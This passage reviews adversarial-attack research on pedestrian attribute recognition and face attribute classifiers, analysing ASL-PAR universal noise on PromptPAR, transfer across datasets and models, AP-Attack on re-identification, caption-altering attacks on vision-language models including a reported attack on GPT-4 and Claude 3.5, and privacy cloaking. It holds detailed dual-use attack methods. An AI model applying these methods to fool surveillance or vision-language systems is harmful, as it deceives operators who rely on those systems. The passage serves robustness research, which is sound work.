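$$\epsilon\Big(\mathbb E\|g_{N+1}\|+\max_{i\le N}\mathbb E\|g_i\|\Big).$$

The bound depends on the gradient of the new task and on the largest gradient among the old ones, but not on $N$. It is always positive, so it cannot show when a new task would help. The paper's experiments are stronger evidence. In the four plotted combinations, most of the increase in vulnerability came from adding segmentation.

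They also tried reducing the influence of dominant tasks during training. For a model that estimated depth with segmentation as the extra task, ordinary PGD raised the depth error by 5.7 times its original value with equal weights, but by only 1.3 times with tuned weights. Auto-PGD, a stronger attack that adapts its step size, raised it by 17 times with equal weights and 18 times with tuned weights. This suggests that tuning the weights had mostly made the model harder to attack with ordinary PGD.

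Mao and colleagues assume that the tasks' gradients are similar in size and average to zero, on the grounds that training has converged. Convergence brings the average gradient with respect to the weights to zero, but the average gradient with respect to the pixels may not be zero. Ghamizi and colleagues instead allow for unequal gradients, and a single task, such as segmentation, can matter a lot.

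The size of the perturbation probably matters as well as the norm. Ghamizi and colleagues describe using $\epsilon=8/255$ for both the L2 and the L-infinity attacks. On a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, the size that Mao and colleagues used for Taskonomy, the L-infinity bound allows perturbations with an L2 length up to 443 times the L2 bound. The L2 test therefore stayed close to the infinitesimal changes for which the theory holds, while the L-infinity test went far beyond them.

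Later work has not settled the dispute. *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still described research on attacking multi-task models as scarce. *GAT* (2023) reports large gains from combining extra tasks with adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. On CheXpert, a medical imaging dataset, the model's area under the ROC curve on attacked images rose from 50% (chance) to 83%. This fits the narrower claim that well-chosen tasks can help, since GAT selects and guides its extra tasks rather than relying on their number.

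## Digital attacks on surveillance benchmarks

Nearly all the direct evidence on surveillance images comes from ASL-PAR, the universal attack that Kong and colleagues released as a preprint in 2025 and published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2026. The attack is digital, meaning it adds noise to an image after the camera has recorded it. The study also includes a small trial with printed patches and a test of one defence.

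### One noise pattern for every image

Kong and colleagues freeze all the weights of a trained PromptPAR model. They start with a random noise image of 224 by 224 pixels, add it to every training image, and adjust it to lower a loss computed on the model's output. After each adjustment, they cap the noise values at 10/255. They go through the training images 40 times in batches of 32, or about 12,000 adjustments for PETA's 9,500 training images.

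The loss is lowest when the model gives a specific wrong description of each person. To write these descriptions, Kong and colleagues sort the attributes into six groups: gender, head, upper body, lower body, feet and hands. (They do not say where age belongs.) Within each group they take the attributes that the person has and swap them for randomly chosen ones that the person lacks. If a group has only one attribute, such as gender, they reverse it. If the person has most of the attributes in a group, there are too few absent ones to swap with, and some true labels stay. Their worked example has 20 attributes:

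| Group | True labels | Shifted labels | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Head | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 2 of 3 |
| Upper body | 0 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 0 0 | 4 of 5 |
| Lower body | 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 1 | 4 of 5 |
| Feet | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 2 of 3 |
| Hands | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 of 3 |

Thirteen of the 20 labels change, but the number of attributes marked as present only rises from seven to eight. Only one attribute, on the lower body, is marked as present in both the true and shifted labels. A model that output exactly the shifted labels would therefore have an instance accuracy of 1/14, or 7%, and an F1 of 13%.

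Kong and colleagues intend the swaps to look like ordinary mistakes, so that nobody notices the attack. *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* explains that removing a label from a classifier that picks one class per image always produces another, whereas a multi-label model can lose a label without gaining one. The swaps therefore add a replacement label. However, if a person has no positive label in a group, the attack has nothing to swap there, as the last row of the table shows. It would never try to add a bag to someone with empty hands, unless the dataset has a separate label for carrying nothing.

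Writing $\tilde y$ for the shifted labels, the attack looks for

$$\min_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le 10/255}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[L_{\text{cls}}(x+\eta,\tilde y)+0.5\,L_{\text{GL}}(x+\eta,\tilde y)\Big].$$

The first loss is binary cross-entropy on the final probabilities. It weights attribute $j$ by $e^{-r_j}$, where $r_j$ is the fraction of training images with that attribute, so an attribute found in 2% of images has a weight of 0.98 and one found in 90% has a weight of 0.41.

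The second loss acts earlier, before PromptPAR mixes the image features with the text. It measures the cosine similarity between the image features and the features of each attribute's sentence. Wang and colleagues use the same loss to train PromptPAR, where it pulls the image of a long-haired person towards the sentence about long hair. With the shifted labels, the noise may instead pull that image towards a sentence about a hat. Kong and colleagues call this part of the attack "semantic perturbation" and call the use of shifted labels in the first loss "label perturbation".

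### Results beside six per-image attacks

Kong and colleagues compare ASL-PAR with six attacks that compute separate noise for each test image. FGSM and PGD are the basic methods. MI-FGSM repeats FGSM steps with momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of the earlier ones. GRA, NCS and ANDA, from 2023 and 2024, are designed to produce noise that transfers between models, using gradients from many nearby or randomly altered versions of the image. All seven attacks have the same L-infinity bound of 10/255. The MSP60K results use the cross-domain split.

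| Attack | PETA mA | PETA F1 | PA100K mA | PA100K F1 | MSP60K mA | MSP60K F1 | RAPv2 mA | RAPv2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.76 | 89.18 | 87.47 | 90.15 | 63.24 | 68.32 | 83.14 | 81.00 |
| FGSM | 63.09 | 62.15 | 59.44 | 60.00 | 52.39 | 53.32 | 55.87 | 57.75 |
| MI-FGSM | 63.21 | 62.26 | 61.08 | 67.90 | 52.41 | 53.33 | 55.85 | 57.72 |
| PGD | 62.37 | 61.37 | 60.52 | 67.14 | 52.56 | 53.58 | 55.42 | 56.97 |
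| GRA | 49.40 | 44.18 | 51.90 | 54.13 | 47.12 | 37.68 | 50.04 | 45.64 |
| NCS | 48.20 | 43.79 | 50.31 | 51.85 | 46.98 | 38.23 | 49.17 | 43.27 |
| ANDA | 47.59 | 37.56 | 51.17 | 46.07 | 47.04 | 35.82 | 51.46 | 41.78 |
| ASL-PAR | 48.25 | 43.29 | 50.85 | 51.42 | 50.78 | 48.58 | 51.71 | 53.04 |

On PETA, ASL-PAR lowers mA from 88.76% to 48.25% and F1 from 89.18% to 43.29%. ANDA produces the lowest F1 on every dataset, including 37.56% on PETA. ASL-PAR roughly matches GRA and NCS on PETA and PA100K but leaves F1 7 to 11 points higher than they do on the other two datasets. On MSP60K, this is partly because the universal noise is tested on three scenes that were not in its training images, while the per-image attacks start from the test images.

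The results for FGSM, MI-FGSM and PGD are hard to trust. The universal noise obeys the same bound as these per-image attacks, so a per-image attacker could choose it too. A well-optimised per-image attack should therefore do at least as much damage, yet PGD left F1 on PETA 18 points higher than ASL-PAR did. PGD barely improved on FGSM on PETA and reduced F1 on PA100K by less than FGSM did, although it was far stronger than FGSM in the tests on object photographs. The preprint gives no step counts or step sizes for these attacks. The steps may have been too few or too small, or the attacks may have mainly increased the loss on labels that were already wrong, since this also raises the summed loss. In either case, these results do not show how well PromptPAR resists a competent PGD attack.

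An mA near 50%, the level of guessing, is roughly the lowest score to expect from a universal pattern. In a linear model, fixed noise adds the same amount to an attribute's logit in every image, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. If the noise raises every "female" logit far enough, the model calls everyone female. It is then right about all the women and wrong about all the men, and its mA for gender is 50%. To reach 0%, the noise would have to turn the women into men and the men into women, and no constant shift can do both. In general, an attribute's mA is

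$$\mathrm{mA}_j=\tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TPR}_j-\mathrm{FPR}_j\big),$$

where $\mathrm{TPR}_j$ is the share of people with the attribute whom the model reports as having it, and $\mathrm{FPR}_j$ is the same share among people without it. If people with the attribute tend to get higher scores, moving the threshold leaves the first share at least as large as the second, and mA stays at 50% or above.

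PromptPAR is not linear, so scores could fall slightly below 50%. But the argument suggests that ASL-PAR cannot make PromptPAR predict the shifted description written for each person, especially the reversed gender. Kong and colleagues do not report how often the predictions matched the shifted labels. The F1 on PETA was 43%, compared with 13% for a perfect match in the worked example, which suggests that many did not.

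An attacker who tailors the noise to each image could in principle push mA close to 0%, so even ANDA's results are unlikely to show the largest drop possible within a noise bound of 10/255.

F1 has no fixed chance level. A model that predicted the same common attributes for everyone, such as trousers and casual clothes, would have an mA of 50% but could still have a fairly high F1. The two scores can therefore rank attacks differently. On PA100K, ANDA leaves a slightly higher mA than NCS but an F1 almost six points lower.

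Precision and recall partly show what kind of errors the attacks cause. Under ASL-PAR, precision on PETA is 46.72% and recall is 41.54%. For a person with seven of the 35 attributes, this means about three are correctly predicted, four are missed and three are falsely added. The total number of predicted attributes stays nearly the same, which is consistent with the swaps. FGSM on RAPv2 has a precision of 67.97% and a recall of 52.52%, so it causes more missed attributes than false ones. Kong and colleagues publish only averages over attributes, so it is unclear whether the attack affects hats more than gender.

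### Which formulas the scores fit

Kong and colleagues give unusual formulas for mA and accuracy. They define mA as the area under an attribute's precision-recall curve, averaged over attributes, and accuracy as the share of all labels that are right, $(TP+TN)/(TP+TN+FP+FN)$. If they had used this accuracy formula for the table, ASL-PAR's accuracy of 29.02% on PETA would mean that 71% of all labels were wrong.

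The numbers do not fit that reading. If $q$ is the share of labels that are truly present, and $P$ and $R$ are precision and recall, then the share of wrong labels is approximately

$$q\left[(1-R)+R\left(\frac1P-1\right)\right].$$

$q$ would have to be 0.81 to match the published accuracy of 82.84% without an attack, but 0.67 to match the accuracy under attack, although the images and their true labels are the same. Both values are also far too high for a dataset in which most attributes are absent from most images.

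The usual instance accuracy fits much better. Precision and recall imply that it should be approximately

$$\frac{1}{1/P+1/R-1},$$

which gives 80.8% without the attack and 28.2% with it. The published figures are 82.84% and 29.02%, and averaging image by image can account for the small differences. On this reading, the person with seven attributes has about 7 wrong labels out of 35, or 21%, compared with 1 or 2 before the attack.

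The mA scores also fit the usual definition. GRA, NCS, ANDA and ASL-PAR all leave mA between 46.98% and 51.90% on all four datasets. If mA were the average area under the precision-recall curve, a strong attack should push it well below 50%, and to a different level on each dataset. This is because a model that ranks people at random has an area about equal to the attribute's frequency, which would be near 5% for something that 5% of people wear. The unattacked PETA and PA100K scores are also identical to those of Wang and colleagues, who list them beside 19 earlier results.

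The F1 scores appear to be averaged over images, as in the work of Jia and colleagues. Calculating F1 from the averaged precision and recall on PETA would give 43.98%, not the published 43.29%. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2024), which involves no attacks, contains the same unusual formulas for mA and accuracy, so the mistake was probably copied from one paper to another without affecting the scoring code.

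### The noise limit, the second loss and a small patch

Kong and colleagues retrained the noise on PETA with parts of the method removed. They also tried adding a square of 30 by 30 pixels to the centre of the image, with no limit on the square's strength.

| Noise | Limit | Losses | mA | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 10/255 | labels only | 49.05 | 45.20 |
| Whole image | 10/255 | labels and semantic | 48.25 | 43.29 |
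| Whole image | none | labels only | 47.27 | 42.62 |
| Whole image | none | labels and semantic | 46.51 | 43.18 |
| 30 × 30 patch | none | labels and semantic | 52.16 | 49.03 |

Adding the semantic loss has little effect. With the limit, it lowers mA by 0.8 points and F1 by 1.9. Without the limit, it lowers mA by a similar amount but raises F1 slightly. Kong and colleagues conclude that both parts of the attack are effective, but the label loss alone accounts for nearly all of the damage. They did not test the semantic loss by itself, and they report no repeated runs, so it is unclear whether differences of one or two points are reliable.

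Removing the 10/255 limit also has little effect, changing mA by at most 1.8 points. This is expected from the threshold argument, because once the noise is strong enough to make the answers almost independent of the person, stronger noise can lower mA only slightly further. Weaker noise would be a more informative test, but the preprint has no results for 4/255 or 2/255.

The patch covers 900 of the 50,176 pixels, or 1.8%, and still lowers F1 from 89.18% to 49.03%. It covers a larger share of the original crop when the crop is narrow, because PromptPAR pads narrow crops with black. A crop twice as tall as it is wide fills a strip of 224 by 112 pixels, and the patch covers 3.6% of that strip, around the middle of the body. The image encoder divides the padded square image into 256 tiles of 14 by 14 pixels. An exactly centred patch covers four tiles completely and touches the edges of 12 more.

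A patch at the waist can affect labels for hair and shoes because the encoder relates every tile of the image to every other from the first layer. The patch may not have this effect on a convolutional network such as ResNet50, whose early features are local, and Kong and colleagues did not test it on one. They also did not test a random or plain patch of the same size, so some of the loss in performance could come simply from disturbing the middle of the figure. That is unlikely to explain most of the loss, because many of the 35 PETA attributes concern other parts of the body or the person as a whole.

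### Moving the noise to another dataset

A universal pattern is more useful to an attacker if it works on images and labels that were not used to make it. Kong and colleagues applied the noise patterns made on PETA and on MSP60K to the other datasets. The table lists mA first, then F1.

| Test dataset | No attack | Noise from the same dataset | Noise from PETA | Noise from MSP60K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
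| PETA | 88.76 / 89.18 | 48.25 / 43.29 | same | 64.65 / 62.08 |
| PA100K | 87.47 / 90.15 | 50.85 / 51.42 | 52.10 / 43.29 | 55.65 / 60.58 |
| RAPv2 | 83.14 / 81.00 | 51.71 / 53.04 | 51.34 / 46.94 | 53.61 / 49.98 |
| MSP60K | 63.24 / 68.32 | 50.78 / 48.58 | 51.37 / 49.27 | same |

Noise made on PETA lowers F1 on PA100K and RAPv2 by 8 and 6 points more, respectively, than noise made on those datasets, and on MSP60K it is nearly as effective as noise made on that dataset. Its success on all three makes it unlikely that the noise works on PETA mainly by exploiting people seen in training, even though they appear in more than half of PETA's test images.

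MSP60K noise is much weaker on PETA, where it leaves F1 at 62.08%, compared with 43.29% for PETA's own noise. It still lowers F1 about as much as the per-image PGD attack did. On RAPv2, it produces a lower F1 but a higher mA than RAPv2's own noise. Precision there is 64.62% and recall is 42.36%, so the noise mostly removes attributes from the predictions.

Kong and colleagues say these differences come from the scenes and the labels. They describe MSP60K's training images as indoor and its test images as outdoor, and note that the noise works better on RAPv2, which was filmed indoors. However, MSP60K's five training scenes include a construction site and a ski resort. The datasets also differ in image quality and attribute lists, and the experiment changes all these factors at once.

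Their second explanation is that RAPv2 has abstract attributes, such as occupation, that overlap with clothing, so trying to change one label in a body-part group may disturb others. This fits the finding that noise from PETA, most of whose attributes each belong to a single body part, does more damage on RAPv2 than RAPv2's own noise. The explanation does not account for the equally large advantage of PETA noise on PA100K.

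PromptPAR's design provides a simpler reason for the good transfer. Each dataset has its own labels and therefore needs its own trained model, but these models share CLIP's frozen encoders and differ only in their prompts and classifier. The tests therefore use new images and labels with almost the same network, so noise that disrupts CLIP's image features on PETA is likely to disrupt them on PA100K.

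### Moving the noise to another model

Kong and colleagues got a very different result when they applied their MSP60K noise to two other attribute models, VTB and MambaPAR. VTB, the starting point for PromptPAR, also combines image features with the attribute names. MambaPAR uses a Mamba image encoder, which reads the tiles in sequence and carries information forward in a running summary instead of comparing every tile with every other.

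| Model | mA before | mA after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPAR | 63.24 | 50.78 | 68.32 | 48.58 |
| VTB | 58.59 | 57.25 | 65.00 | 63.79 |
| MambaPAR | 56.75 | 56.03 | 62.80 | 62.79 |

The noise lowers F1 by 19.7 points on PromptPAR, 1.2 on VTB and 0.01 on MambaPAR. All three models start close to chance (50% mA) on this split, so it is fairer to measure how much of their margin above chance the noise removes. That share is 94% for PromptPAR, 16% for VTB and 11% for MambaPAR. An operator would hardly notice VTB's loss of 1.2 F1 points, though Kong and colleagues call the effect moderate.

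These figures are the best test of the claim that ASL-PAR is a black-box attack. The noise has almost no effect on a model whose weights the attacker has never used. The dataset transfers support a more limited claim, that an attacker with the public CLIP encoders and a PromptPAR trained on other data can degrade the predictions of a PromptPAR they have never seen. This is a realistic threat if surveillance companies build on public encoders. The transfers are not evidence of a threat to systems with private or different encoders, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not produce noise that transfers across datasets and models at the same time.

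The experiment does not settle whether the encoder or the rest of the network blocks the transfer. The standard VTB's image encoder is smaller than PromptPAR's and was pre-trained on different data. Wang and colleagues also trained a version of VTB with PromptPAR's CLIP image encoder, which reached an F1 of 86.97% on PETA. Testing the noise on that version would separate the two explanations. Repeating the model test with the PETA noise would also help, because the MSP60K noise was the weaker of the two in the dataset transfers.

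Two target models are also too few for a general conclusion. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) transferred attacks between four models that match images with text, and found that the same method's success varied substantially with the pair of models.

Noise made with CLIP can transfer well in other settings. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces UnivIntruder, which also produces one pattern for all images. The attacker needs only the public CLIP model, a public set of images and the class names. The pattern pushes each image's features in the direction from the true class name to a chosen one in CLIP's text space. Random changes of scale, rotation and position during optimisation prevent the pattern from depending too closely on one network.

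Xu and colleagues tested the attack on 85 image classifiers. Its success rate reached 99.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 85.1% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They also report success rates of up to 80% against the vision-language models GPT-4 and Claude 3.5.

UnivIntruder's task is easier in one respect, because every image has the same target class, which suits a fixed pattern. ASL-PAR aims for a different combination of labels for each person. It optimises its noise through PromptPAR's own prompts and classifier, with only random cropping and flipping as variation. ASL-PAR's poor transfer may therefore be a weakness of this particular method. An attribute attack that used one fixed target, such as "no backpack" for everyone, and stronger random changes might do better against VTB, but nobody seems to have tried it.

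### Attribute attacks on re-identification

Re-identification systems rank stored images from other cameras by how likely they are to show the person in a new image. *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses attributes to attack these systems. Its method, AP-Attack, transfers much better than ASL-PAR, although the two target different outputs.

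AP-Attack first learns to describe people in CLIP's text space. Its template sentence has five gaps, for the top, lower clothing, hairstyle, shoes and any carried item. Five small networks each turn the image features into a vector for one gap, a "pseudo-word" that need not match any real word. Bian and colleagues train these networks so that the completed sentence matches the right person's images and no one else's.

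In the second stage they train a generator, a network that produces noise for each image, with an L-infinity bound of 8/255. If $S_i$ is the original pseudo-word for gap $i$, $S_i'$ the one after the attack and $S_i^n$ the least similar one among the other people in the batch, the generator minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\max\big(0,\ \|S_i'-S_i^n\|_2-\|S_i'-S_i\|_2+\gamma\big).$$

This term pushes each part of the description away from its original meaning and towards a very different one, until its distance from the original exceeds its distance from the new meaning by at least $\gamma$. A corresponding term does the same to the features of a substitute re-identification model. Once trained, the generator needs no gradients to attack a new image.

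The score is mean average precision (mAP), which is high when images of the right person rank near the top. The drop rate is the share of mAP that the attack removes. In all tests, the generator learned from the DukeMTMC dataset and a substitute model called IDE.

| Target | mAP before | mAP after | Drop rate | Best rival's drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of model, three other datasets | 56.6 | 5.7 | 89.9% | 93.5% (MetaAttack) |
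| Eight other models, same dataset | 65.0 | 6.9 | 89.4% | 73.1% (Mis-Ranking) |
| Eight other models, another dataset | 76.7 | 21.2 | 72.4% | 49.5% (PDCL-Attack) |

The middle row is the closest equivalent to ASL-PAR's test on VTB and MambaPAR, where the dataset also stayed the same. AP-Attack removes 89% of mAP in that row, while ASL-PAR removes less than 2% of either model's F1. AP-Attack also has a large effect when both the models and the data are new, which ASL-PAR could not achieve. The most resistant model in that test was PAT, a Transformer, whose mAP fell from 78.4% to 35.4%.

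Bian and colleagues examined how much of the attack's effect comes from attributes by repeating the hardest test with parts of the method removed. With only the substitute model, the drop rate was 40.3%. Adding CLIP's image features raised it to 63.6%. Using a text description of the whole person instead gave 66.2%, and using the five separate attributes gave 72.4%. The largest gain therefore came from adding CLIP, while splitting the description into attributes added about six points.

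The task of re-identification may also make transfer easier. Mis-Ranking, an older re-identification attack that does not use CLIP, achieved a drop rate of 73.1% across models. A ranking depends on small differences between similar people, so moderate changes in the features can move the wrong person to the top, whereas an attribute label changes only when its logit crosses a threshold. AP-Attack also computes noise for each image, while ASL-PAR uses one pattern for all images, which is probably a considerable disadvantage even with ASL-PAR's slightly looser bound.

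The attack kept much of its effect against standard defences. It lowered mAP from 80.0% to 31.1%, averaged over an adversarially trained model, random image changes and JPEG compression.

Bian and colleagues did not measure which attributes a recognition model would predict for the altered images. The closest they come is a set of examples comparing the pseudo-words with a vocabulary of real words. The nearest real words describe the person correctly for ordinary images, but most are wrong for attacked ones. AP-Attack is therefore a promising method to try on attribute models, especially those built on CLIP, but its drop rates do not measure how many labels it would change.

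### Vision-language models that describe people

An operator could also ask a general vision-language model to describe a person in words, without a fixed list of labels. Two studies from June 2026 give examples of attacks changing such descriptions. In one, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, an attack with an L-infinity bound of 8/255 changed the caption for an image of a baseball player about to hit the ball. With an ordinary CLIP image encoder, the model described a man in a wheelchair with luggage. With FARE, an encoder trained to resist attacks, it described a woman in a red shirt. The study's own versions, also trained against attacks, still described a baseball player.

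*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) shows a similar change, in which a description of a man in a yellow shirt near a taxi became one of an elderly woman on a bicycle. Gender, age and activity all changed, and the false description was fluent, though the bicycle was apparently on the boot of a car. These are selected examples from ordinary photographs, so they show that such changes can happen, but not how often.

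Other researchers use the same technique to protect privacy, altering a photograph before it is shared so that a stranger's model cannot infer personal details. *Who Can See Through You?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 522 images that pairs private questions with harmless ones, because a useful alteration should stop a model from answering only the private ones. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) describes CloakDiff, a method that reduced vision-language models' average performance on sex, income, education, occupation and marital status by 45% and lets the owner restore the original photograph almost exactly.

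*PrivMark* (2026) aims to stop models from disclosing age, gender, race, eye colour and weight, regardless of the question asked or the model used. It searches the answers for keywords that disclose an attribute and for phrases that indicate a refusal. An attack on a surveillance model succeeds if the model confidently gives the wrong gender, but a keyword search may still count that answer as a disclosure. Success rates from privacy studies therefore cannot be read directly as rates of wrong labels. These studies also generally use much clearer photographs than surveillance crops.

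## Experiments that flip one attribute at a time

An operator who searches by one label, such as "backpack" or "male", needs to know how easily an attacker can flip that label. The averages that Kong and colleagues publish don't show this. The most detailed evidence comes from older work on faces, in which researchers attacked 40 attributes one by one. They found very large differences between attributes, but many disappeared when they changed the network or the attack.

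In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) concluded that networks for certain attributes were "generally robust" to small perturbations. This surprised them, because they knew of no other network that had resisted such attacks without special training. In *Facial Attributes*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with a stronger attack and a second kind of network, and most of the apparent robustness disappeared.

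### The networks and the fast flipping attribute method

Both papers use CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 face photographs with 40 yes/no labels each, such as "Young", "Goatee" and "Wearing Hat". Rozsa and colleagues trained 40 networks, one per attribute. Each network outputs a single score, and a score above zero means the attribute is present. For training, they used Euclidean loss, the squared distance between the score and a label of +1 or −1.

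The 2018 paper adds MOON, the mixed objective optimization network, which produces all 40 scores from shared layers. This makes it more like a surveillance attribute model than the separate networks are. Its average test error is 9.06%, compared with 9.20% for the separate networks, but the difference is not statistically significant.

The attack is called the fast flipping attribute method, or FFA. In its 2018 form it works as follows:

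1. Run the image through the network and record the scores $f_1,\dots,f_M$.
2. Copy the scores into a target vector $t$, but set the entry for the chosen attribute $i$ to zero, which is its threshold.
3. Compute the gradient of $\tfrac12\|t-f(x)\|^2$ with respect to the image, treating $t$ as fixed.
4. Move the image against this gradient until the label flips.

Every entry of $t$ except the chosen one equals the current score, so those terms vanish and the perturbation is simply

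$$\eta=-\epsilon\,f_i(x)\,\nabla_x f_i(x).$$

The 2018 paper prints the formula without the minus sign. As printed, it would push the score away from zero. The method needs no true label. It does nothing to keep the other attributes from changing, although the target vector appears to keep them fixed.

Rozsa and colleagues use two methods to find a small image change that flips an attribute label. Line search, which needs less computation, calculates the gradient once and follows it in a straight line, doubling the step each time until the label flips. If the flip occurs between distances of 4 and 8, for example, a binary search of that interval finds the smallest change that works. The iterative method takes a small step, changing no pixel value by more than 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, then recalculates the gradient and repeats until the label flips.

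For comparison, they also ran FGSM on the separate networks, again with both kinds of search. With a single output, FGSM and FFA use nearly the same gradient, but FGSM keeps only its sign. FFA always moves the score toward the threshold, while FGSM can move it the wrong way when the network uses Euclidean loss. For example, if the correct label is +1 and the score is 1.2, the quickest way to raise the loss is to raise the score further.

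### A similarity score in place of a norm bound

A flip counts as adversarial in these experiments only if the altered image has a perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS) of at least 0.95, where identical images score 1. PASS first aligns the altered image with the original, which removes small shifts and rotations. It then computes structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure that compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.

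This threshold cannot be converted into an epsilon. SSIM is an average over many small windows, so an image can score about 0.95 with zero similarity in 5% of them. On a CelebA image of 178 by 218 pixels, that is roughly 44 by 44 pixels, enough to cover a nose. An L-infinity bound of 10/255 would rule out such a change but allow faint noise over the whole face. PASS therefore allows larger concentrated changes than a norm bound does, and flip rates at 0.95 are not comparable with results under such a bound.

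### How often the labels flipped

Rozsa and colleagues randomly chose 1,000 training images and tried to flip each of the 40 attributes in every image, for a total of 40,000 labels per type of network. Because the networks were trained on these images, the results may differ for new faces. The table gives the percentage of correctly predicted labels that each attack flipped. The last two rows are for separate networks trained with softmax loss, a form of cross-entropy in which one output stands for "present" and another for "absent".

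| Networks | Attack | Line search, PASS ≥ 0.95 | Iterative, PASS ≥ 0.95 | Iterative, PASS ≥ 0.99 | Iterative, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, Euclidean | FGSM | 23.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 | 56.6 |
| Separate, Euclidean | FFA | 36.6 | 59.7 | 47.0 | 65.7 |
| MOON, Euclidean | FFA | 44.0 | 73.8 | 49.9 | 84.3 |
| Separate, softmax | FGSM | 32.5 | 67.5 | 21.9 | 88.5 |
| Separate, softmax | FFA | 57.2 | 78.4 | 64.8 | 80.5 |

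At the standard threshold, iterative FFA flipped 59.7% of the correct labels on the separate networks and 73.8% on MOON. A bar chart by Rozsa and colleagues shows large differences between attributes. On the separate networks, most images could be flipped for "Young" and "Big Nose", but none for "Wavy Hair" or "Wearing Necklace". No line-search attacks succeeded for "Wearing Hat" or "Wearing Earrings" either. On MOON, the same method flipped nearly every attribute in at least some images.

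### Attribute, network, loss or attack?

How easily an attribute flips depends partly on the network. "Wearing Necklace" never flipped on its own network but did on MOON. The training loss matters too. Iterative FFA flipped 78.4% of the correct labels on the softmax networks and 59.7% on the Euclidean ones, although their test errors were almost the same, at 9.30% and 9.20%.

The effect of longer training also depended on the loss. Rozsa and colleagues ran line-search FFA on networks after two passes through the training data and again after training had converged. The number of correct labels that flipped rose from 16,371 to 21,218 with softmax loss, but barely changed with Euclidean loss, from 13,621 to 13,268.

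The attack's weakness probably explains more than any of these. With no similarity limit, the attacker may turn the photograph into anything, including a picture of someone else. Every separate network did better on the test set than it would have by always giving the more common answer, so each gives both answers to real photographs. A successful perturbation must therefore exist for every label. Yet iterative FFA failed on 34.3% of the correct labels even without a limit. The search got stuck in these cases, so the failures are not evidence of robustness.

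With no limit, iterative FGSM flipped 88.5% of the labels on the softmax networks and FFA only 80.5%, so FFA failed on at least 8% of the labels even though the cruder method could flip them. The flip rate of exactly zero for "Wavy Hair" is also suspicious, because among 1,000 faces, some should have scores so close to the threshold that a tiny perturbation would flip the label. A zero or wrongly directed gradient is a more likely explanation than a network that resists every perturbation.

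Failed searches also complicate the comparison between MOON and the separate networks. MOON's flip rate is 18.6 points higher with no limit and 14.1 points higher at a PASS of 0.95, but only 2.9 points higher at 0.99. The search seems to reach the threshold more often on MOON, frequently after a larger change. If MOON's labels were generally much closer to flipping, its lead should persist when only the smallest changes count. Mao and colleagues found that an extra task made the main one harder to attack in most of their models, which is the opposite of the headline result. The MOON experiment is weak evidence against their finding because it cannot distinguish a robust label from a failed search.

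### Later measurements

Stronger attacks on face attribute classifiers give little evidence that any attribute is impossible to flip. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that FGSM succeeded about 76% of the time against an undefended convolutional classifier of CelebA attributes, while two iterative attacks succeeded at least 99.5% of the time. The paper does not break these rates down by attribute.

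*Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) describes flipping any one of the 40 CelebA predictions as "very easy" and flipping all 40 at once as difficult. Its experiment searched for changes that would make a classifier predict ten chosen attributes at once, including a hat and a necklace, which were both hard to flip on Rozsa's separate networks. However, it altered generated faces by changing features inside the image generator, instead of adding noise to photographs.

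Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2021) report results for named attributes under a norm bound in *Multi-concept adversarial attacks*. They trained separate ResNet50 networks for a few attributes on CelebA and on UTKFace, another face dataset, and attacked 1,000 images from each dataset with 200 steps of PGD. The UTKFace age classifier predicts only whether a person is over 30.

| Dataset | Attribute attacked | Accuracy before | After L2 attack (ε = 4) | After L-infinity attack (ε = 0.3) |
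|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Gender | 93.8% | 3.7% | 0% |
| CelebA | Glasses | 98.7% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| UTKFace | Gender | 99.0% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| UTKFace | Age | 97.2% | 40.3% | 30.0% |

On CelebA, the attacks almost completely defeated both classifiers, so the results don't show whether gender or glasses is more vulnerable. On UTKFace, accuracy fell further for gender than for age. But the difference between the datasets was larger than the difference between the attributes. The same L2 attack left gender accuracy at 3.7% on CelebA and 33.8% on UTKFace, so the vulnerability of gender classification can vary between datasets even with the same network design.

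The L-infinity bound is also very large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.3 allows changes of about 77 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with ten in the surveillance experiments. The search for a perturbation was probably also poor, because an undefended network still gets 30% of ages right after the attack. Smaller bounds would have been more informative, because differences between attributes show up before accuracy reaches zero.

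### Margin, gradient, rarity and area

In the linear model, the smallest L2 perturbation that flips a label is the label's margin divided by the length of its gradient, so neither quantity alone determines how easily the label flips. Multiplying a network's scores by ten makes every margin and gradient ten times as large without changing any label. A high-confidence "backpack" label can be easy to flip if its score also changes steeply with the pixels.

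Rozsa and colleagues did not publish margins or gradients for each attribute, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether margins or gradients made "Young" easier to flip than "Wavy Hair". The Euclidean loss pulls every score towards +1 or −1, so well-trained networks should have margins of similar size for all attributes. Most of the remaining variation may then come from the gradients, or from searches that failed because the gradients were unhelpful.

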